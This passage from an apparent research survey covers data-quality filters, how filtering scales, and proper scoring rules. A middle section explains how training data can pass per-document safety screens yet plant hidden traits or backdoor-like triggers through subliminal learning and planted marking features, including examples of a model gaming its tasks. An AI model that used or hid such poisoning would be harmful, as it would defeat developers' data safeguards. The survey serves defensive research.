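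The paper also tests a definition of quality based on what a model learns. A clean dataset is "better conditioned" than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data has a lower loss on the dirty data than a model trained on the dirty data itself. Datasets with fewer scrambled documents were mostly better conditioned than datasets with more. Datasets selected by a quality classifier did not follow the same pattern, so a higher classifier score doesn't mean higher quality in this sense. Small trial runs predicted the pattern for scrambled text fairly well, but the experimenters had set the quality levels themselves, which made the task much easier than finding the best filter for real web text.

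### Better classifiers and better filters

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) studied filters for pairs of images and captions. The filters were mostly CLIP models, which measure how well a caption matches an image, and the researchers used them to keep the best-matching pairs. The researchers defined a filter's performance as the performance of a new model trained on the pairs the filter kept.

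Fang and colleagues found no correlation between a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and its performance as a data filter. A model with about 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP could filter just as well.

The data used to train the filter mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million high-quality image-caption pairs and replaced a growing share of them with unfiltered pairs from the web. The filter's ImageNet accuracy fell gradually, but its performance as a filter dropped as soon as a small share of the pairs was unfiltered. The data it selected was then only slightly better than unfiltered data. A likely reason is that training on mismatched pairs teaches a model to accept them, which barely affects how well it recognizes clear images but makes it much worse at rejecting bad captions.

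This result is evidence against using ImageNet accuracy to choose filters, but image recognition isn't quite the filter's task, so a more relevant stage-wise test might work better. A test that needs little compute can also work when the candidates differ less. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) found that filtering performance and performance on other tasks were correlated across checkpoints of the same training run. It cites an earlier experiment with similar results for five models trained for different durations on data from one source. These results support the weak isolation claim for filters that differ in how long they were trained, but not for filters trained on different data.

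Text filters often learn from ratings by a large language model. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of ratings needed by sorting documents into clusters of similar text, rating a sample from each cluster, and splitting a cluster only when its ratings are mixed. They needed to rate fewer than 10% of the text segments. They prove that, with high probability, the kept documents have a high average rating and the discarded ones a low one.

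The proof covers agreement with the ratings, so it can't show that the ratings identify useful training data. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested this separately by training Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Models trained on filtered data had an average relative gain of 1% to 5% on eight benchmarks over models trained on random samples of the same size. The filters used two sets of rating instructions, one for educational value and one for general quality. The two sets produced very different distributions of ratings but similar average gains, so a filter's agreement with either set of ratings would poorly predict the small difference between the resulting models.

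### Filtering too much, and filtering out toxicity

Before these studies, developers commonly assumed that a stricter quality filter would always produce better data. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this with a classifier similar to the one behind GPT-3, whose developers had discarded about 98.7% of their web documents. Gao made six training sets by discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Each set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so the amount of data could not affect the comparison.

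Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The best setting differed between tasks, and some tasks showed no clear trend. Gao suggests that the fall in average accuracy is due to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which selection favours documents whose scores are too high by chance. But as with reward models, independent noise would explain smaller gains but not a fall in accuracy.

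Gao's follow-up test points to a systematic error instead. The share of kept documents that resembled books stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of the web text, then dropped sharply. The share that resembled medical abstracts dropped earlier. The classifier had learned to recognize one collection of web pages, so a strict threshold also removed good text of other kinds. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on its labels can't reveal this fault, because documents are labeled as high quality if they belong to that collection.

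In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) compared quality filters with toxicity filters, which remove insulting, threatening or obscene text. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public datasets. The toxicity filter used scores from Perspective API, a classifier trained on annotated forum comments.

Models trained on data with stricter toxicity filtering wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. The best models for recognition came from an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. Which filter is better therefore depends on what the model is for, even when developers compare filters by training and testing a model on each one's output. A chatbot developer and a moderation tool developer could correctly rank the same filters in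 opposite orders.

The strictest toxicity filter also lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. It removed 39% of the data, which may explain part of the loss. But a quality filter that removed 54% raised average performance by 0.7%, so the amount of data removed can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence on toxic output has one weakness, which is that Perspective API both filtered the training data and scored the models' outputs. Any type of insult it fails to detect stays in the training data and is also missed when the outputs are scored. The recognition tests used separately labelled datasets, so they don't share this problem.

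Quality filters improved toxicity recognition and most question answering, but also made the models write more toxic text, partly because books score highly for quality and also contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. Quality scores were also a poor guide to which subjects would benefit from filtering. Academic and biomedical text received some of the lowest scores, yet performance on questions in these fields improved the most, by about 6% with the mildest filter. Performance on questions about books got worse, despite their high scores.

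### How the best filter changes with scale

Every filter removes some useful text along with the noise. A developer with more web text than the model can use may not need that text. But when computing power is plentiful relative to data, the developer has to repeat the remaining text many times, and repetition eventually stops helping.

Mohri and colleagues examined this second situation. They define the value of a dataset $D$ by its best achievable loss,

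$$\mathcal{L}^{*}(D) = \min_{M,N}\; \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $M$ the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training steps and $\ell$ the loss of the resulting model. The minimum ranges over every model size and training length, so this measure ignores cost entirely. In practice, they increased both until the results levelled off or they ran out of computing power.

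They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The last column below, calculated from the published shares, shows how many times a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat each dataset.

| Dataset | Share kept | Tokens left | Passes in a 10-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered sample | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| Stop-word filter (requires common English words) | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
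| Repetition filter | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| English filter | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline (adds deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million | 711 |

The measure of success was the average loss on three other text collections, two of them mainly educational or synthetic text. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to outperform the four looser filters, even with 100 billion tokens of training. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample had the lowest loss, 3.37.

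The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, an obvious disadvantage, so Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had. With enough training, the unfiltered sample and the looser filters still did better, so a shortage of text wasn't the only reason the strictest filter had done worse with the small sample.

They also added two kinds of junk to the sample: strings of made-up words, and additional web documents with their words in random order. Both harmed small models, but less so as the models grew. For models with 330 million parameters trained on more than about 11 billion tokens, most of the datasets with shuffled documents produced a *lower* loss than the original sample. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently use this without learning to write in random order. The advantage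 disappeared for predictions of a document's first token, where the model has no earlier words to show whether the document is shuffled.

A short formula from the paper's appendix helps to explain when a filter is worth using. Consider a question with one right answer, and let $P$ be the share of relevant training documents that support it, weighted by relevance. If the filter keeps a share $t$ of the supporting documents and a share $f$ of the contradicting ones, the new share is

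$$P' = \frac{tP}{tP + f(1-P)}.$$

Filtering raises the share of supporting documents whenever it keeps a larger fraction of them ($t$) than of contradicting documents ($f$), just as a verifier is useful if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If the share starts at $P = 0.5$, a filter with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$ raises it to 0.67. If it starts at $P = 0.98$, the same filter raises it only to 0.99, because there was little to correct. A very strict filter that keeps 1% of the supporting documents on some topic and 2% of the contradicting ones lowers the share from 0.98 to 0.96. When Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to test questions in four subjects, supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one.

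These results come from small samples, so Mohri and colleagues next tested how the turning point moves with the amount of text. They compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb alone, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. With 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text needed about one pass to beat RefinedWeb on the 670-million-token sample, three passes on a 2-billion-token sample and ten on a 10-billion-token sample. A sample 15 times as large thus required about 150 times as much training. With 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but would never have done so on the largest.

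Extrapolating to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. This is about 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest training runs of the time and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. They got similar estimates by fixing the number of tokens per parameter and by fixing the number of passes, but both methods use the same measured turning points, so their agreement adds little support. The full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, and a good fit within the measured range doesn't guarantee that the trend continues that far.

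The experiments cover only dense models trained in one stage, without synthetic data, planned changes to the data mix, or later fine-tuning. Small samples contain few duplicates, and the text dates from before 2023, so it includes little AI-generated writing. A filter better than RefinedWeb might stay ahead for much longer. The main measure was loss, but benchmark accuracy can improve while loss on good text gets worse, as it did for the 350-million-parameter models in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. Mohri and colleagues did find roughly the same trends on three benchmarks, but with much more noise.

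The gains that Busa-Fekete and colleagues measured are more relevant to a developer with a limited budget, and Mohri and colleagues also expect filtering to remain important when computing power is scarce. The two results are compatible because the ranking of filters changes with model size and training length.

### Why safe documents can make an unsafe dataset

Safety filters, by contrast, are meant to stop the model from learning something the developer doesn't want it to learn. A large model's ability to make good use of messy data doesn't help with this. Developers usually screen documents one at a time, because this takes little compute and is easy to run on many machines at once.

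Let $H(D)$ be the harm from training on a dataset $D$. Clearing each document separately makes the dataset safe only if the harm is roughly a sum,

$$H(D) \approx \sum_{x \in D} h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is a fixed contribution from document $x$. The screen must also be able to detect these contributions, and those it misses must remain small in total. If 100,000 documents each contribute a thousandth of the amount that would trigger the screen, they all pass, but together they contribute 100 times that amount. And if documents interact, two sets can each be harmless alone and harmful together, so no fixed $h(x)$ exists.

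Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows that a filter can miss what a dataset teaches. In the design, as summarized by Nief, Fu and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model told to love a certain animal writes sequences of numbers. The experimenters keep only the correctly formatted numbers and train a "student" model on them. The student then sometimes names the same animal as its favourite, although the training data never mentions it. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter in the original experiments removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, so the trait survived fairly heavy filtering.

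*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) found that the effect extends beyond numbers to faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even with strict checks that the paraphrases added no related content. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. A reader judging these documents by their content would have had no reason to remove them, and might have expected the contradictory ones to have the opposite effect.

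In subliminal learning, the effects of individual documents could still add up, with each contribution too small for any screen to detect. If so, a test of the whole dataset might work even when tests of single documents fail. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes work that looks for such signals by averaging a model's internal representations over an entire dataset. Another option, which *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests, is to record which model wrote the data and test that model for unwanted traits.

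It is unclear how serious the problem is in practice. Most evidence concerns a teacher and student built from the same model, and results for different models are mixed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended strongly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the context. One student named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, so an end-to-end test without the training prompt would have found almost no effect.

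Interactions between documents are a more direct challenge to screening. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on altered examples that were linked to an unwanted trait and shared a marking feature. These examples had little or no effect on their own, but adding clean examples of the same kind, without the feature, led the models to show the trait when the feature was present. In a harmless version of the experiment, where the trait was answering in German, adding clean data raised the share of German answers from 0% to 72% for prompts with the feature, while the share for other prompts stayed at 0%.

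Longer training did not explain the change, because training on the altered examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German answers. The same pattern appeared in a small image classifier, where the planted error became more frequent, rising from 9.8% to 60.5%. In another experiment, the altered examples showed a model gaming its assigned tasks. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 15.7% after training on a mixture with clean examples. Both rates are for the system prompt that had marked the altered examples. The increase was smaller with a similar prompt that the model had not seen in training, and with an ordinary assistant prompt the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

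Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation based on regression. In the altered examples, the task and the marking feature always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the trait. Training tends to link the trait to the much more prominent task, and the model shows no sign of the trait on prompts without that task. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the marking feature as the better explanation. Harmless documents can therefore affect whether the whole set is harmful.

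This undermines a natural way of checking suspicious data, which is to train a model on that data alone. The test measures actual learning but gives the wrong answer because it leaves out the clean data, which also affects what the model learns. The developer would have to train on the intended mixture and then test with prompts that contain the feature, but may not know what the feature is.

This evidence has important limits. Clarke and colleagues constructed the altered data themselves, and apart from the image classifier, they fine-tuned only two small language models, almost always with LoRA. They did not test pretraining. Clean data on unrelated topics usually had a much weaker effect or none. Some sets of altered examples were effective without any clean data, which the regression model doesn't explain. However, contrary to Nief and colleagues' findings, Clarke and colleagues also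 observed subliminal transmission with full fine-tuning, although in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed in a stress test that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Judging a safety filter by what the model can relearn

Screening individual documents can still work well when the aim is to keep a model from learning particular facts, because it is unlikely to learn them unless some documents contain them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for models with publicly available weights. Anyone can train such a model further, so a safeguard gives little protection if further training easily removes it. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

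O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents on hazardous areas of biology and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models' knowledge of these areas with public multiple-choice questions that stand in for truly dangerous information. The first stage of the filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. A classifier then checked the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

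O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The strong version uses only the list of terms and removes 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final part. The weak version is the same in the main part but adds the classifier in the final part, where it removes only 5.0%. The strong version discards more harmless biology, so it would do worse on a test of what share of the removed documents were hazardous. They accepted these mistakes because they considered missing a hazardous document worse than losing a harmless one. They then tested the trained models and found no loss of unrelated abilities.

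The main test was whether the models could relearn the missing knowledge. This is more informative than asking the questions once, because a model that withholds an answer can give the same response as one that never learned it. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, with more than ten times the resistance of the safeguards added after pretraining. Resistance to relearning is a property of the trained model, so no label-based score for the filter could have established this result.

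The same models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A filter can keep knowledge out of the weights, but it can't control what a user or a tool supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues found that one method of changing the model after pretraining added protection against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with hazardous information in the prompt.

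They also tested only one model size, 6.9 billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues' results with shuffled documents suggest that larger models may learn more from the hazardous text a filter misses, so a filter that works at this size may not work as well for a much larger model.

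## Scoring rules and the decisions they stand for

Many stages of a pipeline produce probabilities. A language model assigns one to each possible next token, a quality classifier assigns one to each document, and some judges give the probability that an answer is correct. Developers usually reduce such forecasts to a single score and choose the forecaster with the best score. But every scoring rule that rewards honesty is equivalent to the loss from some decision, so a user with different losses may do better with a forecaster that scored worse.

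### Rules that reward honest forecasts

Let $q$ be the stated probability of an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common scoring rules are

$$\text{Brier}(q,y) = (q-y)^2, \qquad \text{Log}(q,y) = \begin{cases} -\ln q & \text{if } y=1,\\ -\ln(1-q) & \text{if } y=0.\end{cases}$$

Both are penalties, so lower is better. Pretraining loss on held-out text is a logarithmic score, extended from two outcomes to every possible next token.

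A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.9. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and 0.10 for reporting 1. If the penalty were instead the distance between the report $q$ and the outcome $y$, the expected penalty would be 0.18 for reporting 0.9 and 0.10 for reporting 1. That rule is improper, and a forecaster rewarded by it would learn to exaggerate.

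A proper scoring rule guarantees only that a perfect forecast ranks first. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. They cite an earlier empirical comparison in which some proper rules ranked forecasters almost identically and others ranked them quite differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) states that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to another. The choice therefore has to be based on how the forecasts will be used.

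### From a decision to a score, and back

Suppose a user has several possible actions, and action $a$ costs $c(a,y)$ when the outcome is $y$. Given a forecast $q$, the user takes the action $a(q)$ with the lowest expected cost. We can then score the forecast by what the user ends up paying:

$$S_c(q,y) = c(a(q),\,y).$$

This cost-induced score is always proper. If the true probability is $p$, then $a(p)$ is by definition the action with the lowest expected cost, so acting on any other report can't lower the expected cost. The score is often not strictly proper, because two forecasts that lead to the same action get the same score.

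We can also turn any proper rule into a decision in which the possible actions are the reports and the loss from each report is its score. Someone who believes $p$ does best by reporting $p$, so the loss from the best action is the original score. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an adversary tries to guess a secret number by choosing a whole probability distribution over it, and the loss is the logarithmic score. Few people face a decision like that, so this general construction is little help in working out which practical decisions a score represents.

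### A score as an average over thresholds

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) builds a more informative result for yes-or-no events, starting from a single decision about an umbrella. If Alice takes the umbrella, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Where $q$ is the probability of rain, she should take it if $q + 2(1-q) < 4q$, or $q > 2/5$. Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.95 are equally good for her on a rainy day, since she takes the umbrella either way.

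Any choice between two actions, one better if the event happens and the other better if it doesn't, has such a threshold $t$. After removing the costs that no action could avoid and rescaling the rest, a missed event costs $1-t$ and a needless precaution costs $t$:

$$L_t(q,y) = \begin{cases} 1-t & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } q<t,\\ t & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } q\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

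For the umbrella, these two costs are 3/5 and 2/5. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a method of comparison that covers all proper scoring rules and all such two-action decisions. Under mild technical conditions, every proper rule has the form

$$S(q,y) = \int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(q,y)\,dt, \qquad w(t)\ge 0,$$

apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. In other words, a proper score is a weighted average of the costs at every threshold, except that the weights need not add up to 1. (*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.)

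The Brier score has the constant weight $w(t)=2$. If the event happens, the integral of $2(1-t)$ from $q$ to 1 is $(1-q)^2$, which is the Brier penalty for a forecast of $q$. The logarithmic score has the weight $1/(t(1-t))$, which is about 25 times as large at a threshold of 0.01 as at 0.5. Levinstein interprets the weight at each threshold as how often the user expects to face a decision there, multiplied by the average stakes.

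Neither set of weights fits every user. A homeowner deciding on fire insurance cares whether the risk of a fire is 0.01 or 0.0001, so the logarithmic score is a reasonable match in that range. But Levinstein notes that the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters in practice, while the logarithmic score still weights it heavily. Measures that use only the ranking of cases also have hidden weights. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), for a calibrated classifier this area corresponds to a mixture of costs, with weights that make little sense for medical decisions.

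### Two calibrated forecasters

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A fruit grower faces four equally common kinds of night, with different risks of frost. Protecting the crop costs 12, and frost on an unprotected crop costs 100, so the grower protects the crop whenever the forecast probability of frost is above 0.12. The last two columns give the average cost of acting on each forecast.

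| True risk of frost | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 12 | 12 |
| Average: 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 9.5 | 11 |

Both forecasters are calibrated. When A reports 0.70, for example, half of those nights have a frost risk of 0.50 and half have a risk of 0.90, so frost comes on 70% of them. B has the better Brier score, averaging 0.0032 above a perfect forecaster, while A averages 0.0200 above. B also has the better logarithmic score, at 0.020 above a perfect forecaster compared with 0.051 for A. Yet the grower pays 9.5 per night with A and 11 with B.

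B reports 0.10 on nights when the risk is 0.18, which puts its forecast below the grower's threshold. The grower therefore leaves the crop unprotected and loses 18 on average instead of paying 12 for protection. A's errors are larger, but they don't change this grower's decision, which is to protect the crop at 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 alike. B is better than A for a second grower, whose protection costs 60 and whose average cost is 35 with A and 32.5 with B.

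A's reports lead to avoidable losses only for thresholds between 0.50 and 0.90, and B's only between 0.02 and 0.18. With equal weight on every threshold, A's avoidable losses add up to 6.25 times B's, which explains why A's excess Brier score is 6.25 times B's. The logarithmic score gives low thresholds more weight, which lowers the ratio to about 2.5. A rule that gave thresholds below 0.2 ten times the weight of the others would rank A first and would still be strictly proper.

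### When one forecaster is better for every decision

If the forecaster is one stage and the user's decision is the next, the two growers are a counterexample to the strong isolation claim, even for calibrated forecasters. Blackwell's work from the early 1950s identifies the condition under which the claim holds. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) states that one calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another for every decision if its forecasts are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. This means that splitting some of the other's forecasts into higher and lower ones with the same average would produce the first forecaster's.

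Suppose forecaster D reports 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.70 on the four kinds of night. Splitting D's 0.70 into 0.50 and 0.90 gives B's forecasts, so no grower should prefer D to B, whatever protection costs. Splitting D's 0.10 into 0.02 and 0.18 gives A's, so no grower should prefer D to A either. But splitting alone can't turn A's forecasts into B's or B's into A's, so Blackwell's condition doesn't rank A and B.

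Equivalently, the condition is that the better forecaster's reports contain all the information in the other's. Anyone who has B's forecasts can reproduce D's by replacing both 0.50 and 0.90 with 0.70. More generally, the weaker signal can be a randomized function of the stronger one, and *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) uses the term "garbling" for any such function, randomized or not.

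This is why the condition seldom holds between real competitors. Two forecasters with different data or methods will usually each distinguish some cases that the other lumps together, and the condition fails if each does better over some range of thresholds. It is more likely to hold when one forecaster has all of the other's information and more.

The condition also requires calibration, which real forecasters only approximate. But a calibrated forecaster can be less useful than a miscalibrated one with more information. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains half the time. One always reports 50% and is perfectly calibrated. The other correctly reports 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and on the rest it reports 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. The second is miscalibrated but at least as good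 as the first for every decision.

When Blackwell's condition can't rank two forecasters, Feng and colleagues propose measuring the largest advantage that one has over the other in any decision with suitably bounded payoffs. This measure also works for miscalibrated forecasters, and developers can estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes. For growers who stand to lose 100, A's largest advantage over B is 2 per night, reached when protection costs 10, and B's largest advantage over A is 5 per night, reached when protection costs 70.

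### Decision calibration

A user may also want to know whether to believe the losses that a forecast implies. A forecaster is decision-calibrated for a given decision if the expected loss of the chosen action, calculated from the forecast, equals the user's actual average loss. The difference between the two is the loss gap. Decision calibration is weaker than full calibration because it ignores errors that don't affect the losses from this decision. Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021.

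Both A and B pass this test for the first grower. With B's forecasts, the grower expects to pay 10, 10, 12 and 12 on the four kinds of night, an average of 11, and does pay 11. With A's forecasts, the grower expects to pay an average of 9.5 and does. Decision calibration therefore helps the grower judge whether to trust a forecaster, but choosing between forecasters still requires comparing costs. Even a forecaster who reported 0.99 every night would have no gap between expected and actual cost here, since the grower would always protect the crop and pay 12.

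*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) applied both tests to two weather models. One was the operational ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs many simulations of the atmosphere from slightly different starting points. The other was ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each produced sets of 50 forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead.

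The usual score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains that the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the temperature be at most $\theta$?". It therefore gives equal weight to all cost thresholds and to all temperatures. An error around 15°C counts as much as one around freezing, although only the second matters to a fruit grower.

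The two models scored about equally on the CRPS for temperature forecasts 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated growers with different crops and costs. Choosing the machine-learning model lowered growers' costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, but raised them by up to 11% for crops that even mild cold damages. The cost gap also shrank by up to 19% for hardy crops and grew by up to 15% for sensitive ones.

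A second task concerned measures to protect people from heat. The CRPS was again similar for both models, but at high temperature thresholds and ten days ahead, costs were up to 9% lower with the machine-learning model. In the third task, wind-farm operators chose how much power to promise, and the models differed little. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because the operators' decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds, as the CRPS does. If so, a general score like the CRPS is a better guide when the decision depends on the whole range of outcomes.

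The costs are stronger evidence here than the cost gaps. Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap between implied and actual cost for each forecast and then averaged the gaps, so that errors in opposite directions couldn't cancel. But this method can reward overconfidence. Suppose the true risk of frost is 0.05 and the first grower leaves the crop unprotected. A forecast of 0.05 implies a cost of 5, and the actual cost is 0 or 100, so the average gap is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 9.5. A forecast of zero risk leads to the same action and the same costs, but its average gap is only 5. The machine-learning model's temperature forecasts were somewhat too narrow, so the measure may have favoured it.

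The study has other limits. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for such decisions, so they made up plausible ones, and the percentages are the extremes among many settings. They also checked each model against a different weather record, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, the ranking change in the frost task appears in both simulated costs and cost gaps, and the CRPS did not indicate it.

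### Fitting the score to the use

A developer who knows the use can choose the weights to match it. If the costs are known, as they are for the fruit grower, the developer can use the cost-induced score without further theory. The later stages are often too complicated for anyone to write down the weights, and running them for every candidate takes a lot of resources.

In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) propose learning the weights from examples. They start with the CRPS and train a small neural network to stretch some parts of the outcome scale and compress others, so that errors in the stretched parts count more. They train it on past forecasts whose outcomes and resulting profits or costs are known. The score stays proper because the network can only change the spacing of the scale, without reordering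 it, and rescale the final score.

Shahroudi and colleagues compared the learned score with the ordinary CRPS on a simulated fish distributor that decides each month how much tuna to buy before knowing the demand. Unsold fish costs money to store, and unmet demand means lost sales. They measured how closely each score's ranking of the test forecasts matched the ranking by resulting profit. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.15 for the ordinary CRPS and 0.73 for the learned score.

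This is a promising way to use some end-to-end results to build a stage-wise test that takes fewer resources, but the evidence comes from only two subsets of one dataset. The correlation is also across individual forecasts, so it doesn't directly show that the learned score would pick the better of two forecasting models. Shahroudi and colleagues warn that the learned weights may not carry over if the training examples are unrepresentative.

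All of these methods assume that users take the best action for the forecast they receive, but people may use forecasts in other ways. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices practised judging whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They saw the output of a classifier that was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted category.

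When the novices later worked without the classifier, the first group's calibration error had fallen from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the other groups' errors had hardly changed. The best-calibrated display was therefore not the best one for teaching. The experimenters had to test the learners to find this out, because no score for the classifier's probabilities measures what people learn from them.

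### When the users are unknown

A good argument against fitting scores to decisions is that many forecasts have no single use. A weather service can't list everyone who will act on its forecasts, and neither can a company that sells access to a language model. A score fitted to one group of users can also harm another. Choosing A to suit the first grower, for example, would cost the second 2.5 per night. A general score at least doesn't favour a particular customer, and Shahroudi and colleagues accept standard scores as a fallback when the use is unknown.

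Levinstein describes the Brier score as the most egalitarian rule because it gives every threshold the same weight. It is exactly right for someone who will be offered a bet of fixed size at a price drawn evenly from the whole range. But what counts as equal weight depends on the scale used for thresholds. The logarithmic score gives equal weight to equal intervals of log-odds, so the interval from 1:1,000 to 1:100 counts as much as the interval from 1:10 to 1:1. Under the Brier score, all thresholds below 0.01 together have 1% of the weight, which is very little if users are mainly concerned with rare disasters. Equal weight for thresholds also doesn't mean equal weight for people, since thousands of users may have nearly the same threshold.

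A cautious provider could instead limit the most that any user might lose by its choice. With 100 at stake, offering only B costs a grower at most 2 per night compared with A, while offering only A costs up to 5 compared with B. This favours B regardless of how common each threshold is, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

The provider can also publish the users' average cost at every threshold, so that users can look up the cost at their own. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) does this with expense curves for different ways of combining forecasts. Partial knowledge of the users may be enough to settle the choice. If protection never costs more than half of what frost would destroy, A is at least as good as B for every grower, and the provider doesn't need to choose any weights. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to release a model often knows roughly how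 much worse one mistake would be than the other, but has no exact threshold.

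## Grading rules that change the behaviour they grade

The case for proper scoring rules depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome, and on the outcome being observed whatever the forecast was. Frost forecasts meet both conditions. The case is weaker when a forecast determines which outcomes can be observed, or when training changes a model's behaviour to raise its score.

A grading rule is purely a measurement if the behaviour and the outcomes would have been the same without the score. A developer who runs a benchmark once on two finished models is only measuring, but one who trains on the same rule, or keeps whichever version of a model scores highest, is also using the rule to shape the answers. This changes what the answers mean, as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) points out for experiments that pay people by one rule and evaluate them by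 another. If guessing carries no penalty, a blank answer suggests that the student had no idea, but if a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, a blank may only mean that the student was less than 75% sure.

### Advice that changes the decision

Suppose a user asks an expert how likely each of several actions is to succeed, and then takes one. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm introduced the decision rule, the user's method of turning the forecasts into an action. The most natural rule is to take the action with the highest forecast.

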